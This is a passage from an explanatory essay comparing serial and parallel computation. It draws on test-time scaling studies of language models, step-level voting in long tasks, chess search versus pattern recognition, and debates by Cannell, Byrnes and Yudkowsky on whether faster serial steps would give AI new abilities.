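A maze is an intermediate case. If it has ten forks and every wrong turn leads to a dead end, someone who turns at random and never backtracks has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting out. If a thousand people try this, the chance that at least one gets out is 62 percent. With twenty forks, that chance drops to about 0.1 percent. One person who backtracks from dead ends and remembers them will eventually get out of either maze.

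Parallel attempts also require a way to pick the right answer. When several people search a maze, it's obvious who got out, but many problems have no such check. The usual substitute is a majority vote, which works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

### Tracing a route through a network

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task much like the maze. The model gets a shuffled list of links that form two separate networks, along with a starting point and two possible destinations. It must work out which destination is in the same network as the starting point, so guessing is right half the time. Each network is a row of junctions. A short path and a longer one lead from each junction to the next, and a third path is a dead end.

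The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on different kinds of written solution, using the same number of training tokens for each. Some models were trained only on the shortest routes, some on routes that could be longer but had no dead ends, and some on complete searches that included wrong turns. On networks with five junctions, the models trained on complete searches found a valid route every time. Those trained on routes that could be longer succeeded 11 percent of the time, and those trained on the shortest routes never did.

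The models trained on shortest routes couldn't tell which path to take at a junction, so they were in effect guessing. A random walker's chance of taking the shortest route through *d* junctions is 1/(3 × 4^(*d*−1)), which is 1 in 48 for three junctions and 1 in 768 for five. In tests with three junctions, more attempts raised the success rate about as much as this chance predicts. By the same calculation, a model would need about 530 attempts at the five-junction network to have an even chance of finding at least one valid route.

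Three language models with 32 billion weights each, including Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, showed a similar pattern on a smaller network. They needed roughly a thousand tokens in one chain before they did better than guessing, partly because they spent many tokens describing their approach. With shorter chains, a majority vote over many attempts hardly helped.

Mirtaheri and colleagues report that for the small models trained on complete searches, one longer chain always beat several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. But they write that once chains are long enough, using extra tokens for more attempts improves results more than making the chains longer. The claim that a longer chain is always better therefore applies at most to the small models on this one task.

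They also proved a version of the result for an idealized searcher. Suppose each network is a single line of 100 links, and the searcher can look up the neighbors of only one point at a time. It can always find the answer in 99 lookups. With 49 or fewer, its answer is exactly as accurate as a coin toss, so voting over many such answers doesn't improve accuracy.

A circuit can still solve the task in a few rounds by joining short trips into longer ones, as with the rail network, so the task isn't inherently serial. Parallel sampling can't do this because each attempt starts from scratch, without using results from the others. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of separate attempts, not of parallel computation in general.

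The models could also learn to write longer chains. The researchers repeatedly retrained one model on its own successful answers. After four rounds, its success rate at finding valid routes through three junctions had risen from 21 to 92 percent, and its successful chains had grown longer.

### When longer thinking hurts

On easier problems, a longer chain can lower accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model normally used about 385 tokens per problem. When the researchers kept telling it to wait and think more, until it had used 16,000 tokens, its accuracy fell by 11.8 percent. Using the same number of tokens on parallel attempts raised its accuracy by 10.1 percent.

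This is good evidence that forcing a model to continue is a poor use of tokens. It is weaker evidence about the value of depth, because a problem that takes 385 tokens doesn't need a chain of 16,000, and once the model has an answer, it can do little with the extra tokens except reconsider it.

Longer chains also tend to be worse when the model chooses the length itself. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the shortest of several answers to the same question was up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) found that sampling several solutions and keeping the shortest beat majority voting for the same number of tokens.

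However, long chains may be a result of errors rather than their cause. A model that has made a mistake often writes more before it settles on an answer, and cutting its chain short would not correct the mistake. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that on some problems from AIME 2024, a hard high-school math contest, accuracy rose with the length of the chain, then peaked and fell. This fits the idea that each problem takes a certain amount of reasoning, and that chains far beyond that length have usually gone wrong.

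Parallel attempts also have a limit. If a model solves a problem once in ten tries, 22 attempts give it a 90 percent chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, it needs about 23,000 attempts for the same chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this as a plateau, because once the easy problems are solved, each new one often takes exponentially more computation.

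### Recent reasoning models

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares the two strategies using two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B that are the same size, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The direct version had eight attempts at each programming problem and the reasoning version had one, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt.

Neither strategy was consistently better. On the basic problems in MBPP+, the eight direct attempts came within 0.2 points of the reasoning version and used less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, the single reasoned attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and 1.64 times as fast. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the eight direct attempts were 1.3 points ahead and used similar time and energy. But when both versions had 50 attempts, so that the direct version no longer had more, the reasoning version led on all three, by 12 points on LiveCodeBench.

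Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five inexpensive reasoning models in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, counting the computation used to choose between answers as well as to produce them. A single answer could use up to 131,072 tokens, and the other methods could use two or four times as many. The table shows how one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did on 60 competition math problems, with a stronger model for comparison.

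| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Two answers, with a vote | 47 | $0.098 |
| One answer, then a critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Three answers, with the same model as judge | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

The critique and the three answers had the same token limit, but the critique cost only about half as much. At nearly equal cost, the scores for revising one answer and writing two differed by one problem, which is too small a gap to mean anything. The vote was also at a disadvantage, because two votes can only agree or tie. Even the gain from 46 to 52 was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. All these methods started from answers that could already run to 131,072 tokens, so the test measures what a second look adds to a long chain and doesn't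 compare long chains with short ones.

The programming results depended mostly on how the system chose an answer. When it wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the examples in the problem statement, the five models together solved 31 problems they had missed with one attempt, and failed none they had solved with one. They scored 8.6 points lower than with one attempt when the system wrote three programs and asked the same model to judge them, mainly because the model often failed to return a usable choice.

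Yang and colleagues then chose from the same sets of three programs using the examples instead of the judge. Correct submissions rose from 376 to 453 out of 500, and only 457 sets contained a correct program. So in 81 of the 124 failures under the judge, the model had written a correct program but the system didn't submit it.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied much larger budgets, of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Their main experiment used six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They also compared using a fixed total budget for one long attempt with dividing it among several shorter ones. Dividing it worked best on sets of separate questions, such as Humanity's Last Exam and the medical benchmark HealthBench. It worked worst on tasks where the model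 runs commands and changes files, and later actions depend on earlier ones.

Longer attempts helped on some tests and not on others. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by an average of 11.7 points. The test used only 12 of the problems, so the gain is one or two more problems solved per model. On HealthBench, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

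The longer attempts benefited from repeated guessing as well as longer reasoning. A model could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A long attempt with many guesses works partly like parallel sampling, except that the guesses come one after another.

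Some systems combine the two strategies. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a model makes several separate attempts, then reads them and reasons to a final answer. This consistently beat majority voting, and it could recover the right answer even when fewer than half of the attempts had found it. Similarly, a person reading sixteen solutions can pick out the right one by noticing that it avoids a mistake in the others.

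### What an equal number of tokens leaves out

Two methods that use the same number of tokens can require different amounts of computation. In a single chain of 16,000 tokens, attention makes about 128 million comparisons between tokens in each layer, while sixteen chains of 1,000 tokens require about 8 million in total. The extra computation may be a small share of the total in a large model, but it grows quickly as chains get longer.

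The long chain also has more memory: by the end, it can draw on 16,000 tokens of its own notes, while each short chain has at most 1,000. If the long chain does better, the reason could be its extra successive steps, its extra notes, or both. A fairer test would let short chains work at the same time and share their results.

*Parason* (2026) comes closer to this by training a model with 8 billion weights to split parts of its reasoning into parallel branches and then join them. With the longest path through the branches limited to 2,048 tokens, the best version solved 34.7 percent of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 16.8 percent for a version that had not gone through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Some of the work in an ordinary chain of thought evidently doesn't have to happen in sequence. But the two versions were trained differently, so part of the gain may come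 from better training.

Many benchmarks also depend more on knowledge than on depth of reasoning. A model that has never learned about a drug interaction is unlikely to work it out from first principles, however many tokens it writes. This may be why HealthBench scores hardly moved. Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers put inherently serial problems in a separate category so that researchers can measure progress on them. None of the math, programming and medical tests above does this, so a gain from longer chains can't show that the problems required longer chains.

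### How far a chain can run before it fails

A longer chain helps only if the model can carry out the steps correctly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. It then gets a list of these words and has to look up their numbers and add them.

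Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed when the list had more than six words. Reasoning models did far better. The researchers looked for the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the per-step error rate that would produce this result if every step were equally reliable and the model never corrected a mistake.

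| Model | Longest list | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

A small difference in accuracy on single steps can make a large difference in how long a chain a model can complete. On a test of single steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would score about 99.99 and 99.8 percent, but GPT-5 can complete a chain 18 times as long. Both models are from 2025, and their scores matter less now than this pattern.

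Errors can also lead to more errors. In another version of the task, the model got one word at a time and reported the new total after each. When Sinha and colleagues replaced some of its earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more mistakes later on, and larger models were no more resistant. The Qwen3 models didn't have this problem when they reasoned before each answer.

The same study compared voting to reasoning at an equal number of tokens. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B answer directly many times at each turn, until it had used as many tokens as one reasoned answer, and took the most common result. Voting helped slightly but was still far less accurate than reasoning. If the model can't add the numbers reliably without writing anything down, most of its votes are wrong.

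Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding a list of numbers is not truly sequential, because a computer can add them in pairs at the same time. So they repeated the test with a chain of two-by-two matrices (small grids of numbers) to multiply in order. Theorists believe that the number of parallel steps this takes must grow with the length of the chain. Without reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices. This is weak evidence about long chains, because a single product already takes eight multiplications and four additions. The matrix task also has a parallel shortcut, since matrices can be multiplied in pairs.

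Models have trouble keeping their place in a long task as well as doing arithmetic. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models written procedures to carry out and checked each step. In 95-step procedures, the models completed an average of 28.4 percent of the steps, or about 27, before their first mistake. In longer procedures, a larger share of first mistakes came from skipping a step or using the wrong earlier result. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter while working through a series of items. Inserting extra blocks of text disrupted the counter far more than it disrupted the work on each item.

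Researchers differ on whether such failures are random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that small, random errors explain how accuracy falls on several simple repetitive tasks. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes failures that cluster at particular stages, and runs that show signs of trouble before they fail. Real projects contain both easy and hard steps, so the formula that multiplies the same reliability for every step probably fits them less well than it fits adding a list of numbers.

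### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to prevent errors in a long chain of steps. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, language models working alone almost always failed with more than five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

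In MAKER, the model produces one move per call. Each call includes the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model outputs the next move and the resulting position. The next call includes that move and position but no other history. The written position works like the note that Turing's human computer leaves before a break.

The system generates several answers for each move and accepts one once it has three more votes than any other. It discards replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these are often signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

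If each vote is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of accepting the right move with a required lead of *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The chance of completing the whole puzzle is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. The table gives the result for 1,048,575 moves.

| Reliability of one vote | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
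|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Practically never | Practically never | Practically never | Practically never | 98% |
| 99% | Practically never | Practically never | 34% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | Practically never | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A lead of one means accepting the first answer. At 99.9 percent reliability, that would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three takes only about three times as much work and almost eliminates the mistakes. A billion moves would need a lead of four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves. Since the votes for one move can run at the same time, the waiting time grows only in proportion to the number of moves.

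Voting on the final answer helps only if whole attempts often succeed, and a million-move attempt almost never does. Voting after every move catches an error before the next move depends on it. This parallel work makes a very long chain possible without shortening it.

The puzzle doesn't require such a chain, because each move can be worked out from its number without going through the earlier ones. The disk to move depends on the position of the last 1 in the number's binary form. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so it moves the third-smallest disk. MAKER therefore shows that a language model can carry out a million steps reliably, but not whether doing so would solve anything that a shorter computation could not.

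Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model its strategy, so it never had to decide how to divide the problem into steps. In a preliminary test, a version of the system had to work out how to break up multiplications itself. It correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and about 95 percent of the six-digit pairs. The result is promising, but multiplication has well-known steps, and a business plan or a scientific question may not divide as easily.

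### Where voting fails

Voting relies on the model being more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If only 40 percent of votes are right and the rest agree on the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of accepting the right answer to 23 percent, and requiring a larger lead reduces it further.

MAKER came close to this problem at move 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. Some replies misread the list of disks on one peg and took the bottom disk for the top one, so they all counted as votes for the same illegal move. The right move eventually won, but the run would have ended if this misreading had been slightly more common.

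In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where such errors are common. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of *n* pieces by sliding and jumping them, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Most moves were easy for the models, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. With 13 pieces on each side, which requires 195 moves, the system that voted on single moves never finished.

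When the votes on a move disagree, the remedy is to have the model work out the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before it. A mistake often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which can allow the model to detect and correct it. The system then uses these longer sequences to take a vote on the current move.

With this change, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76 percent of runs. GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, went from solving the 15-piece puzzle in none of its runs to solving it in all of them. A few more steps in sequence let the models get the hardest moves right, which extra votes on a single step could not do. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models tend to fail on different moves, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the errors that one model keeps repeating.

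## Replacing steps with learning, memory and tools

Amortization means doing long computation in advance, through learning, so that each later answer takes few steps. A child who knows the multiplication table no longer has to add eight seven times to work out 7 × 8. Similarly, a puzzle move that GPT-5.2 got right only by working eight moves ahead would be easy for someone who had solved the same puzzle a hundred times, because they would remember the result of their earlier reasoning.

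People can also settle for a rough answer, or hand the long chain of steps to a computer. Each of these substitutes works well on some problems and fails on others.

### Chess at high speed

Chess players can choose a move by looking ahead, recognizing the kind of position, or both. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared world-class players with weaker experts. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot found that the best players picked out promising moves much earlier but didn't consider many more moves. World champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

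In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this by arguing that experts have memorized many "chunks", or familiar groups of pieces, which bring good moves to mind. Gobet's computer model of chess thinking needed about 150,000 chunks to approximate a grandmaster. Of the moves it examined, 85 percent came from stored patterns and the rest from general rules of thumb. The model still looks ahead, but its memory greatly reduces the number of moves it has to consider.

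If grandmasters rely mainly on recognition, they should lose little when they have to hurry. Gobet and Simon tested this in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), using matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents at once. Including four more matches, Gobet puts Kasparov's median performance at 2682 on the Elo scale. Kasparov's tournament rating was mostly between 2700 and 2800 in those years, so he lost perhaps 20 to 120 points. A player with a 100-point advantage can expect to score about 64 percent, and one with a 400-point advantage about 91 percent.

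Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst disagreed in 2003, after using a chess program to count blunders by top grandmasters. A blunder was usually a move at least a pawn and a half worse than the program's choice. Players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds. If each game lasts 40 moves, that is one blunder every five classical games and one every three or four rapid games. Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial. Gobet replied that a sixfold cut in thinking time should have hurt play far more if search were the key to chess skill.

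Gobet's inference is weaker than it looks, because a sixfold cut in thinking time doesn't reduce the depth of a search very much. For a player who considers three moves in every position, looking one move further ahead triples the number of positions to examine. With a sixth of the time, that player loses fewer than two moves of look-ahead. A modest rise in blunders is therefore compatible with either theory. Gobet also points out that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between top players.

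Blitz games, which last about five minutes, reduce thinking time further. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* found that results in blitz tournaments accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in ratings, although players had less than 5 percent of the usual time. The same people therefore tend to be good at both speeds. But someone who calculates well in three minutes may also calculate well in seven seconds, so the result doesn't show how much of players' skill is recognition. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* found that in online games and world championship matches, differences in skill predicted results less well at faster speeds, which suggests that strong players benefit from slow thinking as well as recognition.

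Even blitz chess leaves time for far more than a hundred neural steps per move. A player who makes 40 moves in five minutes averages 7.5 seconds on each, enough for 750 to 1,500 neural steps or 30 to 75 conscious mental operations. So these studies can show that grandmasters need less search than one might expect, but they can't show how well anyone could play without search.

### A network that plays without looking ahead

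A neural network of fixed depth offers a cleaner test, because it can't use extra time to look ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a network, trained at Google DeepMind. The researchers took positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. The largest training set contained 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. The network learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone.

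The largest version had 270 million weights in 16 layers. It scored each legal move separately and played the one with the best score. It reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, so the first figure is a better measure of how it compares with people in fast games than of its general strength.

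The network could not have done this by memorizing positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that was not in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues also tested it on 10,000 chess puzzles. It solved 95.4 percent of them, although only 1.33 percent of the puzzles started from a position in the training data.

By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, a network of this size has a depth of about 1,000 simple operations. A chain of about 64 simple neurons, at 16 operations each, would match that. Half a second allows 35 to 100 neural steps, so a chain of that length would fit. In Stockfish's 50 milliseconds, a processor running at 3 billion clock ticks a second completes about 150 million ticks. Training had compressed much of what Stockfish finds in that time into the network's very short chain of operations, though the network's signals are far more precise than a neuron's.

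Search still improves play a lot. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open project that uses the same approach. Both programs use a network to evaluate positions, and can play either by evaluating only the positions one move ahead or by exploring further with 400 rounds of search.

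| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | Not tested |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | Not tested | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds for the whole position | Not tested | 2935 |

Searching raised Leela's rating by 440 points, enough to score about 93 percent against the version without search.

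The two Stockfish results are close to a direct comparison of serial and parallel work. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so both versions used about 1.5 seconds in total. The first version searched each move separately, while the second could use its results for one move to set how much time to spend on the others. The second version was 224 Elo points stronger, which means it would score about 78 percent against the first.

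Recognition can also work in positions that are difficult for search. Later in 2024, the Leela team published its own transformer in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. In one example, the model found the only move that led to a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break down, and correctly evaluated the game as a draw. A program that searches 20 moves ahead may still predict a win for the side with more pieces. The model also found a long king march that the English grandmaster Nigel Short had made famous. The team chose these positions as illustrations, so they don't show how often the model succeeds.

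### What practice costs

Replacing search with stored knowledge brings diminishing returns as a network grows. When Ruoss and colleagues increased their network from 9 million to 136 million weights, its tournament rating rose by 234 points. Doubling it to 270 million added only 40 more. They concluded that closing the remaining gap to Stockfish might take a better design or better training rather than a larger network.

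Amortization also doesn't eliminate the long computation. Stockfish spent enough time labeling the training data to think for 1.5 seconds about each of 500 million positions. That much computation makes sense for a network that will play millions of games, or for a player who has to move quickly, but not for a question that comes up once. People likewise need a lot of practice. In the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell estimates that a professional player of the board game Go plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training.

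Chess makes this kind of learning unusually easy, because the rules never change and Stockfish can label any position in a fraction of a second. No program can do the same for business plans or theories in physics. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) quotes AI researcher Paul Christiano's observation that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than a person. Christiano thought science makes better use of the human brain, but was unsure how much better. Success in chess is therefore poor evidence about how far practice can shorten scientific reasoning.

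Practice helps only if new problems resemble old ones. Rivest's time-lock puzzle has no known shortcut without the secret primes, so training a network on the answers to a million such puzzles would give it no pattern to use on the next one.

### When a rough answer is enough

Some long calculations come close to the answer early. One way to find the square root of 2 is to start with a guess, divide 2 by it, and take the average of the guess and the result as the next guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.414216, which is off by about two millionths. Each step depends on the one before, and the steps could go on forever, but few people would need a fourth. Memory can also reduce the number of steps. Starting from a remembered value of 1.4 gives a more accurate result in one step than starting from 1 gives in two.

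As far as anyone knows, a solver who has done 79 trillion of the 80 trillion squarings in Rivest's puzzle still can't say anything useful about the final number.

Chess falls in between. Ruoss and colleagues' network sorted the chance of winning into 128 ranges, each less than one percentage point wide. In a quiet position, several moves may be almost equally good, so a small error hardly matters. In a tactical position, only one precise sequence may work, and a position that looks nearly the same may require a different move. The network failed 4.6 percent of the puzzles, 23 times the 0.2 percent failure rate of the version of Stockfish that had labeled its training data.

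People have a similar weakness. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), chess players made quick choices in tactical and strategic positions. Less skilled players had more trouble with tactics, which depend on short, exact sequences of moves, than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure.

An opponent can also look for the positions where a rough judgment is wrong. A method that is right 95 percent of the time may do much worse against someone who steers toward the other 5 percent. Approximation is safer when nobody is trying to exploit the errors, or when a wrong answer does little harm.

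### A person with a computer

Bernard Fabrot solved Rivest's puzzle by having a program do all the squarings. Anyone with a laptop can run billions of serial steps a second, far more than with pen and paper. This seems to undermine the idea that a machine with fast steps would have an advantage over people, since they can run fast steps on a computer too.

The argument works when a person can state the whole procedure in advance, as with repeated squaring, which takes a few lines of code. But much of what experts know is hard to write down, and a processor can't carry out a judgment that nobody has managed to put into a program. A grandmaster can't list 150,000 chunks, and a nurse who notices that a patient looks worse than the test results suggest may be unable to explain why.

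If the person keeps the judgment and leaves only the calculation to the computer, the computer has to wait. Suppose someone played chess with Leela's method but judged the 400 positions personally, at one second each. Every move would take almost seven minutes, and a 40-move game more than four hours. If each move required a million judgments, a single move would take eleven and a half days. A 3-gigahertz processor would run through 3 billion clock cycles during each judgment.

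Amdahl's law limits how much a tool can speed up a person's work, because the person's own part doesn't get faster. If each step of a task takes a minute of arithmetic and two seconds of judgment, a computer that does the arithmetic instantly makes the whole task only 31 times as fast.

The person can reduce the waiting by judging only the final results. An engineer might have a program test a million wing shapes with a formula and then look at the ten best. People get much of the benefit of computers this way, and it is enough for many jobs. It fails when the formula rejects designs the engineer would have recognized as promising.

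People can also try to put their judgment into the program. An earlier version of Stockfish used rules of thumb from human chess players to judge positions, and Stockfish 16's network learned from that version's estimates. The processor can then apply a form of that judgment at every step without human input. This approach builds a machine that combines judgment with fast serial steps, so it doesn't support the argument that people with tools have everything a machine could have.

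A language model that runs programs through text is slow to give the computer instructions, as a person with a laptop is, though the delay is shorter. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-token request takes 0.4 seconds to write, and the processor that will carry it out goes through more than a billion clock cycles in that time.

### A small, fast coprocessor

Cannell's post *Brain Efficiency* started a debate about whether a mind could use fast serial steps internally. He argued that the brain is close to the physical limits for a computer with its energy supply and uses nearly the smallest possible number of successive steps. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, questioned what the brain's design could show about other designs.

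Byrnes imagined a method for interpreting images that needs far fewer operations in total, but has to do 1,000 of them in sequence. At 5 to 10 milliseconds each, a brain would take 5 to 10 seconds to make sense of one image. Evolution would not have produced such a method, because an animal couldn't wait that long to see a predator. So its absence from brains is no evidence that it doesn't exist. Byrnes thought it plausible that image processing gains little from 1,000 successive steps, but was less willing to assume this about reasoning or planning.

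Cannell replied that counting operations ignores the time and energy needed to move data. A signal on a chip travels at about 100 million meters a second, so it takes about a nanosecond to cross 10 centimeters. If each step depends on data from a distant part of the memory, a computer of that size can take only about a billion steps a second, however fast its processor is. Moving data also takes energy, so a parallel method that keeps its data close to where it uses them may use less energy than a serial one, even if it does more operations.

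Cannell's point about energy is sound, but Byrnes was mainly concerned with delay. He gave the example of a boss who wants a program to return the sine of an angle within two clock ticks. The programmer has to store a giant table of answers. With ten ticks, the program could first subtract any full turns from the angle, which would allow a much smaller table. With 200 ticks, it could calculate the sine from a formula and would need no table. A brain with slow neurons may often be like the program with two ticks, using a lot of memory because it has no time to calculate.

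*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons, as a "massive workaround" for the neurons' slow signals. If this is right, a machine with faster parts might manage without much of that machinery. But this is one hypothesis, and researchers still debate what the cerebellum does.

Byrnes proposed that an AI could combine "a big parallel processor, and a small fast serial coprocessor". The large processor would do the recognition and judgment, while the small one would handle work that needs many quick steps in a row. The two could exchange results thousands or millions of times a second, which a person and a laptop can't do. Byrnes was unsure whether this would help.

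Chess programs already work somewhat like this. In AlphaZero and Leela, a fast program tracks the possible continuations and selects a position to examine, a wide network evaluates it, and the program uses that evaluation to help select the next one. Search adds more than 400 rating points, which is good evidence that the combination can work, at least in a game with exact rules.

A larger network usually evaluates positions better but takes longer, so a chess program can run it fewer times in the same period. Ruoss and colleagues note that developers therefore design their networks to be fast, even at some loss of accuracy. A coprocessor that had to wait for a huge network after every step would spend most of its time idle.

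### The success of wide, shallow networks

The strongest evidence for Cannell's view is that the most successful AI methods, like the brain, are wide and fairly shallow. A language model has billions of weights but usually fewer than a hundred layers. Cannell argued that evolution and AI research search for good designs in very different ways, so if both arrived at similar networks, those networks are probably close to the best available. Byrnes considered this weak evidence, partly because AI researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain. Cannell answered that researchers had tried many other approaches, which worked less well.

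Hardware may also have influenced the result. Cannell notes that a graphics chip has tens of thousands of arithmetic units, while an ordinary processor with a similar number of transistors has a few dozen cores that run only somewhat faster. Researchers with graphics chips can test a wide network quickly, but a method that needs a million small steps one after another leaves most of the chip idle, so they have had less reason to explore such methods and less chance of finding a good one.

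The success of wide networks is convincing for vision, where people and machines both do very well with few successive steps. It is less convincing for tasks that people find slow and difficult. In footnotes, Cannell limits his argument about efficient circuits to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and grants that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers. He also leaves out the multi-step methods that people learn and use to develop new theories in physics, which are among the methods most likely to benefit from a fast serial processor.

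## Would more serial depth give AI new kinds of ability?

A machine that combined a wide network for judgment with a fast processor for long chains of steps would be quicker than a person. Whether it could also do things people cannot depends on what "cannot" means.

### Four meanings of "people cannot"

A task may be impossible for people even with unlimited time and paper. It may be possible but take longer than a lifetime. People may be able to do it with tools but not in their heads. Or they may be able to do it, but too slowly for the answer to be useful.

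| Meaning | Example | What would remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not in principle | Deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop | Nothing, since no computer can do it either |
| Not in a lifetime | Doing the 80 trillion squarings of Rivest's puzzle by hand | Faster steps |
| Not without tools | Working out a thousand rows of Rule 110 in one's head | Pencil and paper |
| Not in time to matter | Calculating tomorrow's weather by hand | Faster steps, or many people working in parallel |

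In principle, more serial depth cannot let a digital computer do anything a person couldn't, because a person with enough time and paper can run the same algorithms. The remaining dispute is over how much limits on time, memory and tools matter.

Carrying out a procedure is also different from understanding it. Someone could copy out a proof symbol by symbol, without a mistake, and have no idea what it proves. So people might be able to check a machine's discovery without being able to understand it.

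### Yudkowsky on time and numbers

Yudkowsky (2013) makes the fullest case for the value of long chains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He describes time as a resource that lets events happen one after another, and calls this resource "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could invent the transistor until someone else had discovered electricity and spread the news. In his view, long chains of such discoveries account for most of the difference between the 11th century and the 21st, and many of the steps would have been hard to take in parallel.

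Yudkowsky compares a computer with the longest conversation people could have had. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks by now. A processor from 2013 performs about 10^14 operations in sequence in a day. He grants that a multiplication is a rather simple event, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much thinking a day of computing contains.

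A general reason to prefer speed to numbers is that one worker who is a hundred times faster can do the jobs of a hundred ordinary workers one after another and finish at the same time, but the hundred can't replace the fast worker on an inherently serial job. However, the fast worker has only one memory and one set of blind spots. A hundred mathematicians with different training may try approaches that one mathematician would not think of in a hundred years.

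Yudkowsky's evidence includes a 1999 chess match in which Kasparov played a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The match doesn't compare faster thinking with a larger number of thinkers, because neither side could think faster than ordinary people. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and concedes that this weakens the evidence substantially.

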